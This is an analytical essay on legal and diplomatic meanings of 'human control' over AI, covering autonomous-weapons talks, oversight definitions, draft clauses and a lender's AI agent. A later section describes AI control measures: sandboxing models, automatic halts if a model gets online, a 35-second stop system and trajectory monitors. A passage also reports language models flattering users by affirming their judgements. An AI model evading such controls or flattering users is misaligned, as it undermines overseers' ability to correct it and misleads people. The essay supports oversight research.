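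The lender should bear the loss, because it set the workload, profited from the speed and could change both. Charging the employee would not prevent the next mistake, since a replacement would have the same 58 seconds. The software company should contribute if its product had a defect that the lender could not reasonably have found. None of this requires a dedicated legal concept of control, although a list like Silva Urdaneta's would make a court less likely to overlook the workload.

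The applicant may still struggle to prove that the lender should pay. If a careful reviewer would have caught only 40% of such errors, a proper review would more likely than not have missed this one, so a claim based only on the rushed review would fail. Some legal systems instead compensate people for a lost chance, which would give the applicant 40% of £2,000, or £800. Silva Urdaneta would allow this where appropriate, but English courts accept it only in some kinds of case. The applicant might do better to argue that the lender was negligent to use software it had not properly tested.

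Either claim could fail at the first stage, because English courts are reluctant to recognise a duty of care to protect people from purely financial loss. A test of the employee's control would not remove that obstacle. Data protection law, which the Taskforce left out of its statement, also lets people claim compensation from an organisation whose breach of the rules caused them damage, unless the organisation proves that it was not responsible in any way. If the lender wrongly treated the employee's click as meaningful involvement and denied the applicant a chance to contest the refusal, the applicant could argue that a hearing would have revealed the bank's error. The applicant would bring that claim against the lender and would not have to prove that the employee was careless.

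## Human control in commitments between states

When states promise one another to keep AI under human control, the wording matters more than it does for a borrower suing over a refused loan. The borrower can ask a judge how much control the lender's employee really had, but states usually have no judge to turn to. They have argued longest about the wording for autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person approving each one. Many governments and campaigners want a treaty that requires *meaningful human control* over the use of force, which could make the phrase a dedicated legal concept.

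### Two formulas

Article 36, a British campaign group, introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013. In a 2016 briefing paper for the group, Heather Roff and Richard Moyes based the idea on two premises. The first is that a machine applying force without any human control is unacceptable. The second is that a person who presses a fire button when a computer prompts them, without understanding what is happening, doesn't have control in any substantial sense. Roff and Moyes called for predictable, reliable and transparent technology, accurate information for its user, a chance to act in time, and someone to hold accountable.

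The US had already chosen different words in a 2012 Defense Department directive, revised in 2023, which requires designers of autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

Control is a relationship between a person and a weapon, and a person can exercise judgement without it. A commander who weighs the risk to civilians and then launches a missile that nobody can recall has exercised judgement but has no control over the missile afterwards. The word "appropriate" also allows the level of judgement to vary. In a 2018 paper for the UN talks, the US argued that no fixed level suits every situation, and that the key issue was whether a weapon carries out its commander's intentions. A defensive gun that must hit an incoming missile within seconds might therefore need no human decision about each shot.

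Neither adjective provides a test. The American directive does provide a procedure, under which senior officials must approve certain autonomous weapons before development and again before the military fields them. But it binds only the US military, and the government can rewrite it. In June 2026, President Trump ordered an update within 90 days, according to 谭 (2026), in *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款*, a report by the Chinese news agency Xinhua. The government had not published the new version by late September.

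### A philosophical account

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, try to work out what the campaigners' phrase should mean. They adapt a theory of moral responsibility on which people control their actions if those actions come from a process that responds to reasons and is the person's own. The "system" in their account includes the people and procedures around the machine, and it must meet two conditions:

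- **Tracking:** the system responds to the human moral reasons that matter in the circumstances, and to the facts that bear on them.
- **Tracing:** at least one person involved in its design or use understands, or is in a position to understand, what it can do and why others may hold that person responsible for the effects.

Neither condition requires a human in the loop, and an accident from the Iraq war shows why that might be sensible. On 23 March 2003, an American Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado jet returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The battery's computer had classified the jet as an anti-radar missile, and the operators had about a minute to decide whether to fire. A British inquiry found that the computer's criteria covered anti-radar missiles worldwide and were much broader than the threat from Iraq required. The jet had also failed to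 answer the signal used to identify friendly aircraft.

The battery failed the tracking condition because the computer, crew and procedures together could not respond to an overwhelming reason not to fire. A rule that required only human approval would not have helped, because the crew did approve the shot. Narrower criteria for that battlefield would have improved tracking without giving the crew anything more to do.

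Tracing is harder to judge. The designers understood the software but not this deployment, and the inquiry found that the crew had trained more on generic threats than on recognising false alarms. The commanders who placed the battery and chose its procedures were probably in the best position to understand the danger. If so, tracing leads to them rather than to the crew.

The account clearly improves on counting signatures, but a treaty would still have to specify whose reasons matter when a general and a humanitarian lawyer disagree, and how reliably the system must respond to those reasons. A weapon that correctly distinguishes soldiers from civilians 95% of the time could still be intolerable, even though it usually responds to the right reasons.

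### Control for what?

Jovana Davidovic (2023), in *On the Purpose of Meaningful Human Control of AI*, applies the argument from purpose to control. She identifies five common purposes: safety and precision, responsibility, dignity, democratic consent, and the stability of institutions. The first three are familiar from oversight in general, while the last two concern decisions made far from the person who fires the weapon. If the purpose is democratic consent, a parliamentary vote on whether to deploy a weapon may do more than an operator who approves its targets. Precision may also depend mainly on engineers who set and test the weapon's limits months before a battle.

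Linda Eggert, in *Rethinking "Meaningful Human Control"*, questions whether control can solve the problems that lead people to demand it, which concern compliance with the law, dignity and responsibility. There are grounds for doubt about each. A person can make a weapon's decisions less lawful as well as more lawful. If it is degrading to be killed by a machine, a supervisor who set its search area the day before does little to change that. The Patriot crew had the power to hold fire, but without the right information this power is a poor basis for blaming them.

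A supporter of the concept could reply that control is only one of several things a treaty should require. That is reasonable, but the treaty would then have to state what control adds to the requirements for accuracy and accountability.

### What the negotiators wrote

Governments began discussing autonomous weapons in 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty with separate protocols on weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. They decide by consensus, so a single state can block a proposal. More than ten years after the talks began, SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, reported consensus on core principles, including that international humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, applies to these weapons and that humans must stay responsible for decisions to use them.

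In 2023, the CCW's members asked a group of government experts to formulate the elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature" (Automated Decision Research, *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE*, 2026). That wording left open whether the instrument would be binding. The group's Dutch chair produced a draft in 2024 and kept revising it. The drafts used the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which combines the American interest in judgement with the campaigners' interest in control.

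The phrase became weaker in later drafts. The November 2024 version banned the use of weapons that operate without such control, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The version of 18 December 2025, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), omits that ban. It still prohibits weapons that nobody could use lawfully, and the use of weapons whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit. It now describes judgement and control as "needed to ensure" compliance with IHL. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1* explains that the chair had also moved the phrase from the part on existing law to the part on duties specific to autonomous weapons. The move could suggest a new duty, which several states later denied.

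The December draft also describes an autonomous weapon as one that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator intervening in those tasks. A weapon that waits for a person to approve each strike therefore falls outside the description, and the control that the draft requires cannot mean a human in the loop. It has to come from decisions before the attack and from the ability to stop the weapon. The draft proposes measures for this:

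- a human assesses the legal obligations, within a responsible chain of command;
- the users limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements;
- the weapon cannot significantly change its own mission parameters without human intervention;
- people can deactivate the weapon in time, or it can disable or destroy itself; and
- the weapon operates within a defined perimeter and attacks only military objects.

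An inspector could check most of these measures more easily than "control". But the draft sets no numerical limits for them, so an army could comply with the second measure by choosing a very large area and a very long period.

### The argument over word order

At the expert group's last session, the chair suggested changing the phrase to "control and human judgement". The UN's *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript, records the debate. Israel welcomed the change because the old order could suggest that a person must control the weapon continuously. The UK supported it because some controls that keep a weapon lawful are not human, although the judgement must be. Pakistan objected that "control" without "human" might suggest that a machine could control itself. Human Rights Watch (2026) wanted "human" to modify both words.

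The dispute over grammar reflected a substantive disagreement about when control must be available. The chair's draft let people exercise control "directly or indirectly", provided they determined from the anticipated effects that the attack would be lawful. Pakistan argued that a state could satisfy this condition by making the determination in good faith, even if it could not restrain the weapon afterwards. Its delegate said that acting with care is different from having the capacity to act. Israel, by contrast, worried that the condition might require a human determination for every use, which it said international humanitarian law does not require.

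Singapore thought people could not control a weapon throughout its operation, because an air defence system may have only seconds to respond. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) avoided this problem by interpreting the law as requiring people to control a weapon's effects in a specific attack, but not necessarily to control the weapon directly. This is close to Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracking condition, because a well-chosen limit can prevent unlawful effects without anyone watching the weapon.

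Suppose an army sends a drone to hunt tanks in a ten-kilometre square for six hours. After two hours, families fleeing a nearby town drive into the square. Norway argued that the duty of constant care can require people to reassess an attack when circumstances change, and that they must be able to apply their new judgement to the weapon. On that view, the army would need a way to call off the drone. Israel thought that people could also exercise judgement and control through measures taken before use, so limits set at launch might be enough if the attack still complied with IHL. Both states could accept a sentence that requires control and human judgement, even though they might disagree about whether the army must be able to call off the drone.

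### How the talks ended

The most concrete requirements were dropped. *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (IANS, 2026), citing the Washington Post, reports that the US and Russia forced out a requirement for people to review targets selected by AI. The two countries' diplomats also removed a requirement that weapons operate in a "predictable and reliable" way during the final 15 hours of talks, according to *US and Russia Led Efforts to Drop 'Human Review Safeguards'* (Yu, 2026). Roff and Moyes had included predictability and reliability in their list ten years earlier.

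The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026. At a preparatory meeting, the chair said the report contains a requirement of control and human judgement (UN, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, transcript). Shortly before the adoption, Türkiye stated for the record that these words create no legal standard beyond existing IHL and do not require constant direct control, according to another UN transcript. Russia told the preparatory meeting that human control is important for complying with IHL, but that each state should decide what form it takes. Human Rights Watch, in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), criticised the report for not fully reflecting the progress made, but considered it a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty.

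Political support for an AI weapons treaty was broad. In October, 163 countries voted for a UN resolution on the subject, and the Peruvian ambassador who would chair the relevant committee proposed completing a draft protocol by 2028 (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). The ICRC was still calling on states to preserve "meaningful human control" two days before the CCW's review conference was due to end (ICRC, 2026, *Autonomous weapons*).

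The conference did not agree to negotiate a treaty. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that opposition from major military powers, including the US and Russia, prevented an agreement. The expert group instead has 2027 and 2028 to "elaborate" an instrument, and states will decide after the text is finished whether it is binding. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives a treaty supporter's account of the last night. In this account, the proposal at about 2:00 was to "negotiate" an instrument that included prohibitions and restrictions. By 3:30 Russia's objections had changed "negotiate" to "elaborate", and the prohibitions and restrictions had been removed. The Swiss government, whose ambassador presided, called the result a significant step forward. Meaningful human control has not become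 a term in any CCW protocol in the thirteen years since Article 36 introduced it.

### Did vagueness help?

The vagueness of "human control" helped governments keep talking, because states that would never have agreed to approve every strike could still discuss it. The talks narrowed the dispute. By September 2026, even Norway and Pakistan, which wanted a strong text, accepted that the term does not imply constant direct control. The main questions left were hard, but much clearer than whether control is "meaningful": whether a commander must be able to act on a changed judgement, and whether the listed measures are compulsory.

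However, agreement on the phrase did not settle either of them. Canada and Israel treated the measures as options that depend on the situation, while the ICRC regarded all of them as a minimum. Russia's endorsement of human control rules out very little if each state can choose the form. The title of a legal analysis published by EJIL: Talk!, *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), ends with the question "Consensus Without Agreement?", which describes the control clause well. If one army can recall its drone and another cannot, and both can claim to comply, the clause does not establish whether a drone must be recallable.

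The September deletions removed the requirement for people to review targets but kept the general requirement of control, which suggests that some states accepted the phrase partly because it committed them to so little. In domestic law, a judge can clarify a vague word by deciding a case. The CCW has no court to do this for its members, and under the consensus rule any state that benefits from the vagueness can block a clarification.

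### Human control of AI in general

In November 2026, governments also used "human control" in promises about advanced AI made outside the weapons talks. There the phrase often refers to something broader than a commander's control of one weapon in one attack, because the promises are partly about whether humanity keeps control of AI as a whole.

On 30 November the UK Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, called for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and warned of a tipping point at which AI improves itself without human direction. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026) announced that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (Business Quarter,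 2026) reports that Burnham has indicated these principles should come before a dedicated British AI bill, so a British statute is unlikely to define the terms first.

The US and China gave different accounts of the talks between Presidents Trump and Xi in Shenzhen. Catherine Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, reports that Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" without giving details, while China's account said that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America (2026), in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, found no written statement from the talks that included this agreement. The Chinese wording covers all AI but doesn't define "control", while Bessent's covers only military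 decisions and requires human involvement, which the Patriot crew had.

In an earlier and much more specific promise, Xi and President Biden affirmed in November 2024 that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The promise concerned one decision, so a government that let software launch a nuclear missile would plainly have broken it. It was not a treaty either, though, and neither side can easily verify it.

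Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. The US, China, Google and Meta did not. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that the signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common risk limits.

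| Statement | What it promises | Who has committed to it | Test of human control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnham's statement and the planned Manchester Compact | That humans always keep control; principles on oversight, disclosure and checks | Nobody yet; Britain will seek agreement in 2027 | None so far |
| China's account of the Shenzhen talks | To keep AI always under human control | China and the US, by China's account | None |
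| Bessent's account of the same talks | Human involvement in military decisions made with AI | Both leaders, by Bessent's account, but not in writing | Only that a human is involved |
| Paris Call | Outside testing where appropriate, and alerts about serious incidents | Six countries and ten companies, as a declaration | None reported |

The Paris Call may be the easiest of these to check, because a signatory either shares an alert about a serious incident or doesn't. Its promises cover the information people need to control AI, but not what they should do with it. A test for the danger Burnham described would have to go further. It could specify who can halt the training of a self-improving system, how quickly, and what evidence would oblige them to do so. The Manchester Compact could include such a test in ordinary words, but any government that agreed to it would give up the freedom to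 decide what control means.

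## One concept, several duties or none

A legislature can settle a definition and leave the courts to enforce it, which a conference of states usually cannot do. It could define meaningful human oversight once for every law that requires it, write separate duties for separate purposes, or add no new concept and control AI systems by other means. Researchers have developed a version of each option. None includes a draft statute, but each is fairly easy to turn into a legal clause.

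### One concept

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, build their definition from an objective. They take the main aim of oversight to be reducing risk, and ask what a person needs in order to do that reliably. They arrive at four conditions:

1. causal power: the person can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects;
2. epistemic access: they know enough to recognise the risk and what would avert it;
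3. self-control: they can choose any course of action open to them and carry it out; and
4. fitting intentions: they want to reduce the risk, while giving other interests their due weight.

Each condition can fail while others hold. An overseer whose stop button doesn't work lacks causal power, however well they understand the danger. Someone who watches a fleet of self-driving vehicles may have a working button and good information, but they lack self-control if the job is so dull that any normal person's mind would wander. A racist who oversees a university's admissions software may have all the power, knowledge and self-control the job needs, but use them to override high rankings for applicants of colour.

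Sterz and colleagues argue that a person with causal power, epistemic access and self-control is morally responsible for reducing the risk. An effective overseer is therefore a morally responsible person with fitting intentions. They warn against treating this as a definition of legal responsibility. Still, their account would suit a legislature worried about moral crumple zones, because the same lack of power or knowledge that makes an overseer ineffective also means the overseer is not to blame.

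The definition also reveals gaps in the AI Act's list of five abilities. The list covers power and knowledge fairly well but has almost nothing on intentions, and it requires overseers to understand the system's output without mentioning its input. An employee who can interpret a credit score perfectly may still miss that someone typed the applicant's income without its last zero. Officials have begun to use this work, and the EDPS takes its definition of human oversight from it.

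The conditions require "sufficient" knowledge and "fitting" intentions but set no threshold for either. Sterz and colleagues leave these words vague on purpose, because a factory robot requires different things of its overseer than an admissions system does. They also concede that the conditions are better for judging whether oversight is effective than whether something is oversight at all.

Baum and Laux define an overseer as someone who is systematically prepared to consciously monitor a system and intervene if necessary, and is in a position to do both, in order to substantially reduce the risks from AI. An employee who must click "approve" on every file is in the loop, but is an overseer only if they are also ready and able to supervise the process, which excludes someone who just rubber-stamps decisions.

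The framework by Gaube and colleagues, developed from a 2025 research seminar at Dagstuhl in Germany, defines oversight as an arrangement rather than a person. Oversight is deliberate human activity, often spread across an organisation, in which people monitor a system and intervene to reduce its risks. It is effective to the extent that it makes harm less likely and less severe. In one of their examples, software flags possible bleeding in head scans and emergency doctors decide on treatment. A senior radiologist audits the diagnoses, and a safety officer watches for a decline in the software's performance. The doctors do the task, while the radiologist and the safety officer oversee it. Gaube and colleagues expect most organisations to need oversight of individual outputs, of patterns over time and of compliance with the law, usually by different people.

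A legislature that wanted a single concept could base it on the four conditions:

> Where the law requires human oversight of an AI system, the organisation using it must ensure that the overseers can change or stop what the system does, know enough to tell when they should, can stay attentive and act on their judgement, and intend to reduce the risks the system creates. What is sufficient depends on the circumstances.

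### Several duties

In *Three legal forms of human oversight of AI and ADM*, Goldenfein objects to treating oversight as one thing, a mistake he finds in several bodies of research. He argues that experimental researchers generalise from highly stylised simulations, and that philosophers describe the value of human agency without looking at real examples of automation. He also argues that researchers who borrow from ergonomics ignore context and end up recommending a new strategy for every system.

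He instead sorts oversight by how organisations arrange the work. The law may require an overseer to serve as a "final decision-maker", a "system operator" or a "supply chain input". California's doctors, who must determine medical necessity themselves, look like final decision-makers, and Uber's safety driver looks like a system operator. "Supply chain input" suggests a worker whose checking a company can buy in as a service, such as a contractor who reviews flagged posts for a platform.

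According to Goldenfein, each form of oversight gives the overseer a different relationship with the organisation that controls the automation, and each distributes accountability differently. Managers can use oversight to balance legal compliance, efficiency and liability. This would explain why oversight remains so popular with regulators even though he considers the evidence for its benefits so poor. He overstates this evidence when he says studies consistently find no improvement in performance, because people do improve results on tasks they are better at than the machine. But his argument for separating the forms doesn't depend on that claim.

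That argument supports separate duties, since a requirement that suits one form can be useless in another. An operator needs controls that work at short notice, while a final decision-maker needs some independence from the machine's suggestion. However, the forms do not tell a legislature what each duty is for. A loan officer who makes the final decision might be there to correct errors or to listen to the applicant. Legislators would have to choose the purposes themselves, and might write:

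> (1) If a lender refuses credit and the applicant asks for a hearing, an employee must hear the applicant's case. The employee must know the reasons for the refusal and have authority to reverse it.
>
> (2) A lender must check a random sample of its decisions every month and correct any pattern of error or discrimination.
>
> (3) An organisation that lets an AI agent act for it must limit what the agent may do and be able to halt it within one minute.

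### No new concept

Some lawyers would be content with the duties of judgement that officials and doctors already owe. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, also doubts that human oversight works as a legal safeguard, but he wants much more than existing law. He examined 41 policies from around the world, 20 of which restrict "solely" automated decisions, and found two flaws. First, most research suggests that people cannot reliably provide the oversight the policies require. Second, by relying on that oversight anyway, the policies make faulty or controversial algorithms look acceptable and let vendors and agencies shift accountability onto junior staff. Crootof and colleagues describe a similar mistake, the "MABA-MABA trap", in which policymakers add a human to fix an algorithm's failings. The name comes from lists of what "men are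 better at" and "machines are better at".

A more precise definition would not answer either of Green's objections. If people cannot oversee algorithms effectively, defining the task better won't help them, and an official label such as "meaningful" could make a bad algorithm look more respectable.

Green proposes institutional oversight, which has two stages. First, an agency must justify in writing why an algorithm is appropriate for the decision, and provide evidence that any human oversight it plans to rely on works. If the algorithm is untrustworthy or violates fundamental rights, the agency may not use it, even with a person overseeing it. Second, the agency must publish its justification, and cannot use the algorithm until the public has reviewed and approved it.

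The proposal is about governments. A legislature that wanted to extend it to companies would need a substitute for democratic approval, and a regulator is the obvious candidate:

> An organisation may use an AI system to make or recommend significant decisions about people only if it has first published evidence that the system is suitable and that any human oversight it relies on is effective. The regulator must also have approved the use after public consultation.

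### The lender under each clause

The hypothetical lender's two employees have less than a minute to review each credit decision. On the earlier figures, their review raises the number of wrong decisions per day from 50 to 68.

The lender's reviewers would probably not meet the general definition. They have causal power if they can reverse a refusal, but they cannot learn enough about an applicant in under a minute, and anyone would find it hard to maintain self-control while reviewing files for eight hours without a break. If the lender rewards speed, the reviewers' intentions may not fit the role either. The lender could help by sending them only the 100 files the software marks as uncertain. Sterz and colleagues list this kind of preselection among the features that help oversight.

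The case for one concept is less unified than it looks, though, because the leading definitions would lead a court to examine different things:

| Definition | What a court would examine | Result for the two employees |
|---|---|---|
| Sterz and colleagues | Each overseer's power, knowledge, self-control and intentions | They fail, mainly for lack of knowledge |
| Baum and Laux | Whether anyone is ready and able to supervise the process | They only approve decisions, so the lender may have no overseer |
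| Gaube and colleagues | Whether the whole arrangement reduces harm | They fail, because errors rise |

Suppose the lender hires 21 people who spend ten minutes on every file but still create more errors than they correct. They have authority, training, time and good intentions, so a court might well find that they meet the four conditions, even though they would fail a test of whether oversight reduces harm. A legislature that wants one concept still has to decide whether to define it by the overseer's attributes or by the result.

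Under the separate duties, the lender could take both employees off approvals. The 30 half-hour challenges a day assumed earlier would fill 15 of their combined 16 hours, leaving an hour for six careful checks a day, or about 120 a month. The software's 50 daily errors would stand until a hearing or a check found them, though that is 18 fewer errors than before. But the sample is so small that if the software mistreats one applicant in 500, the lender can expect to come across such a case only about once every four months.

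The approval clause would make the lender test its plan first. If a trial showed that reviewing every file adds errors while reviewing only the uncertain ones removes some, a regulator should reject the first plan and might approve the second. Neither of the other clauses clearly requires a lender to find this out before its applicants are harmed. But the evidence goes out of date, because a review that helps with today's software could do harm once the software improves. Approval also gives nothing to an applicant whom the software wrongly refuses. That person would have to rely on existing rights, such as the right to human intervention under the Consumer Credit Directive.

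### An agent with nothing to approve

Suppose the lender also uses an AI agent to manage 2,000 overdue accounts. In a ten-hour day the agent takes 20,000 small steps, such as reading a payment record, moving a due date, sending a reminder or adding a £12 fee. No single step seems important enough to review, and a person would need about 56 hours to approve them all at ten seconds each. Yet a borrower could receive five reminders and three fees because the agent misread one payment.

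The lender can limit what the agent does and keep the power to halt it. OpenAI has described doing both with its own models during research. According to its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, the company keeps models in isolated environments while it develops them. It trains them without internet access, and a job stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has got online. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes the central system of the same name, which is connected to every research job in which a model produces output and stops that output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The output also stops if the system itself goes down, so the models don't keep running unsupervised.

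OpenAI describes a monitor for models that work for long periods, which reviews the whole course of action as well as single steps. It can pause the work and alert the user, who decides whether the model should continue. The lender would need something similar, because a single £12 fee looks normal and the fault is visible only in the pattern of fees.

The 35 seconds begin when a person or monitoring system decides to intervene. The lender's agent would take about 19 more steps in that time. If nobody notices the fault for eight hours, it will already have taken 16,000, so detecting a fault quickly matters far more than stopping the agent quickly. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, from August 2026, addresses hesitation by making a pause the default. Staff should pause a flagged run unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.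 If the lender adopted this rule but let the agent keep working during the investigation, the agent would take another 1,000 steps. A fixed limit has no such delay. If the agent cannot add more than £600 in fees a day, a fault can produce at most 50 wrongful fees a day, even when nobody is watching.

The general definition covers this agent, but a court would have to work out what the definition requires. An employee who can halt the agent has causal power, but it is harder to say what they must know about its 20,000 steps. Baum and Laux's idea of an anticipatory mode is useful here. In this mode, the person asks whether the limits on possible decisions are tight enough, rather than whether each decision was acceptable. They must set those limits for this particular use and be able to revise them after seeing what the agent does, because limits fixed permanently by the developer are only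 design rather than oversight.

This is hard to reconcile with the same paper's definition of an overseer, which requires conscious monitoring. An employee who sets good limits on Monday and never looks at the agent again would not meet that definition. Baum and Laux also say that overseers need a view at least partly independent of the system, which an employee who reads only the agent's summary of its work would lack.

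The specific duty to limit and halt agents is much easier to apply. An inspector can ask to see the limits, order a halt and time it. OpenAI's system would pass with 25 seconds to spare, according to the company's own figures. But the duty works because its drafters thought of agents. If they had written only the duties on hearings and samples, the clause would not have covered the overdue accounts.

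The approval clause has a different gap because it covers "significant decisions", and the lender could argue that its agent makes only trivial ones, even if it makes thousands of them. A better draft would refer to the combined effect of a system's actions. The regulator would then have to assess an agent whose tasks change from week to week, and could sensibly approve its limits and halt system but not every use. Even that would increase openness, since OpenAI chose to publish its 35-second figure and another company could withhold its own.

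### The people around the overseer

Several people control the lender's agent. One employee sets the limits, another answers the alerts, and the software company's engineers can change how the agent behaves. Banks (2026) argues in *Humans-around-the-loop* that oversight in general depends on relationships like these, and that the law focuses too much on the relationship between a machine and its designated human.

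Banks starts from the idea that professionals' expertise keeps developing through work with colleagues, developers and the people whom decisions affect. AI may weaken those relationships. A confident risk score gives a professional less reason to ask a colleague for advice, and she cites a study in which leading language models affirmed their users' judgements 49% more often than humans did. People who get used to such affirmation may become less willing to hear criticism.

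The lender's employees split the files between them and have no time to compare notes. Each might see two or three odd refusals that involve the same bank. Together they could recognise a pattern, but only the software company could correct it, and the employees may have no way to reach its engineers.

A well-trained employee may know less and less about the work once colleagues stop talking to one another. This is a problem for any definition that lists the qualities of an overseer, and for duties that refer to "an employee". The definition by Gaube and colleagues avoids more of this problem because it provides for oversight by several people and requires someone to allocate the work. A statute can hardly require colleagues to have useful disagreements, but it could require a lender to give reviewers time to discuss difficult cases, and require providers to answer reviewers' reports. Much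 of what Banks says about AI and working relationships is still a prediction, so a legislature might reasonably try such duties in a few sectors first.

### Rules and standards

Lawyers have long debated whether to regulate by rules, such as a speed limit, or by standards, such as a duty to drive reasonably. Green explains that rules make decisions consistent and predictable, while standards allow for individual circumstances, and that no balance is objectively correct. In 1992, the legal economist Louis Kaplow argued that rules are expensive to write, because someone has to work out the details beforehand, while standards are expensive to apply, because people have to work out the details in each case. Rules therefore make most sense for conduct that is common and fairly uniform.

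Lenders refuse credit to applicants every day in much the same way, so it is less work for a legislature to decide once what a hearing involves than for every lender and court to decide separately. AI agents do very different jobs, so a statute that set detailed limits for all of them would get many of the limits wrong. A maximum time for halting an agent is easy to state and test, but one minute might be far too long for an agent that trades shares.

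The clauses compare as follows:

| | One general definition | Separate duties | Approval before use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty for companies | Low until courts or regulators explain what is "sufficient" | High in the situations the duties name | Low before approval, high afterwards |
| Typical box-ticking | A memo with four headings and a favourable answer under each | A halt button that works, with nobody on duty to press it | A trial on unusually easy cases |
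| Coverage | Every system for which the law requires oversight, including new kinds | Only what the legislature foresaw | Every system within its scope, but mainly at the time of adoption |
| Enforcement | Hard, because a court must examine knowledge, attention and motives | Easier, because a lender either held the hearing or did not | Easy against unapproved use, hard when the evidence is doubtful |

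The general definition should be the hardest to satisfy with paperwork alone, since a court can examine what happened beyond what the memo records. But a court may not do so for years, and until then the lender is judging itself. Another danger of paperwork, according to Sterz and colleagues, is that overseers who must file a report after every override may stop overriding results, even when they know they should, because they fear they could not justify doing so.

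Approval has a weakness similar to the one Green finds in human oversight. Once the regulator has approved the lender's software, the lender can answer every complaint by pointing to the approval. This is less likely with public review than with a private assurance, but few people will read a statistical report on credit scoring.

A legislature can also combine a standard with rules. The UK did something like this when it put "meaningful human involvement" into statute and let ministers make regulations specifying cases that do or do not qualify. The standard gives courts a test for unexpected systems, and the regulations, if ministers make them, give companies some certainty about common ones.

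### Why a purpose is not a definition

The argument from purpose was that nobody can test oversight without knowing what it is for. Each rule on oversight may therefore need a purpose, but it does not follow that all the rules need a single definition of meaningful oversight.

A hearing gives applicants a chance to change the lender's mind, a monthly sample reveals patterns, and limits restrict what a faulty agent can do. None of these duties contains the word "meaningful", and a court could apply them all without it. Schwemer and Koivisto's plan to consolidate the EU's definitions is compatible with separate duties, because two laws can share a definition of review and still require it for different reasons.

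Sterz and colleagues accept that a different objective, such as accuracy or accountability, could produce a different definition of effectiveness. They see no obvious conflict between these objectives and their own proposal. But their proposal does conflict with the aim of slowing a system down, because a clerk who approves share trades only to delay them would fail a test that required knowledge of the risks. Conversely, an overseer could meet all four conditions for reducing risk and never listen to an applicant.

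Their best argument for a definition is practical. Article 14 of the AI Act already requires that people be able to oversee high-risk systems "effectively". Technical standards create only a presumption that a system complies, so in a dispute a judge will have to decide what the word means. If every lower court decides this alone, the same software could be lawful in Lisbon and unlawful in Vienna. Courts will have to define the word whatever the legislature does, so it would be better to have one careful definition early.

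This is convincing for Article 14, where the legislature chose the word and gave oversight one broad aim. Supporters could extend it to other laws by taking the purpose from each statute and requiring courts always to ask about the four conditions. The clerk who slows down trading would then pass, because delay requires almost no knowledge. Someone who hears appeals would need to know the reasons for the refusal and be willing to change their mind. A judge with this list would be less likely to overlook workload or incentives, and could apply it to an AI agent before the legislature had written any duty for agents.

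But the definition settles less when the answer depends more on the purpose. If a credit statute says only that oversight must be meaningful, a court cannot learn from the four conditions what the lender's employees were there to do. If the statute does state the purpose, judges can ask about power and knowledge without a definition, much as the Amsterdam court did when it examined the qualifications of Uber's staff. The definition would still make all courts more likely to ask the same questions, and it would give them a starting point for a system that nobody foresaw.
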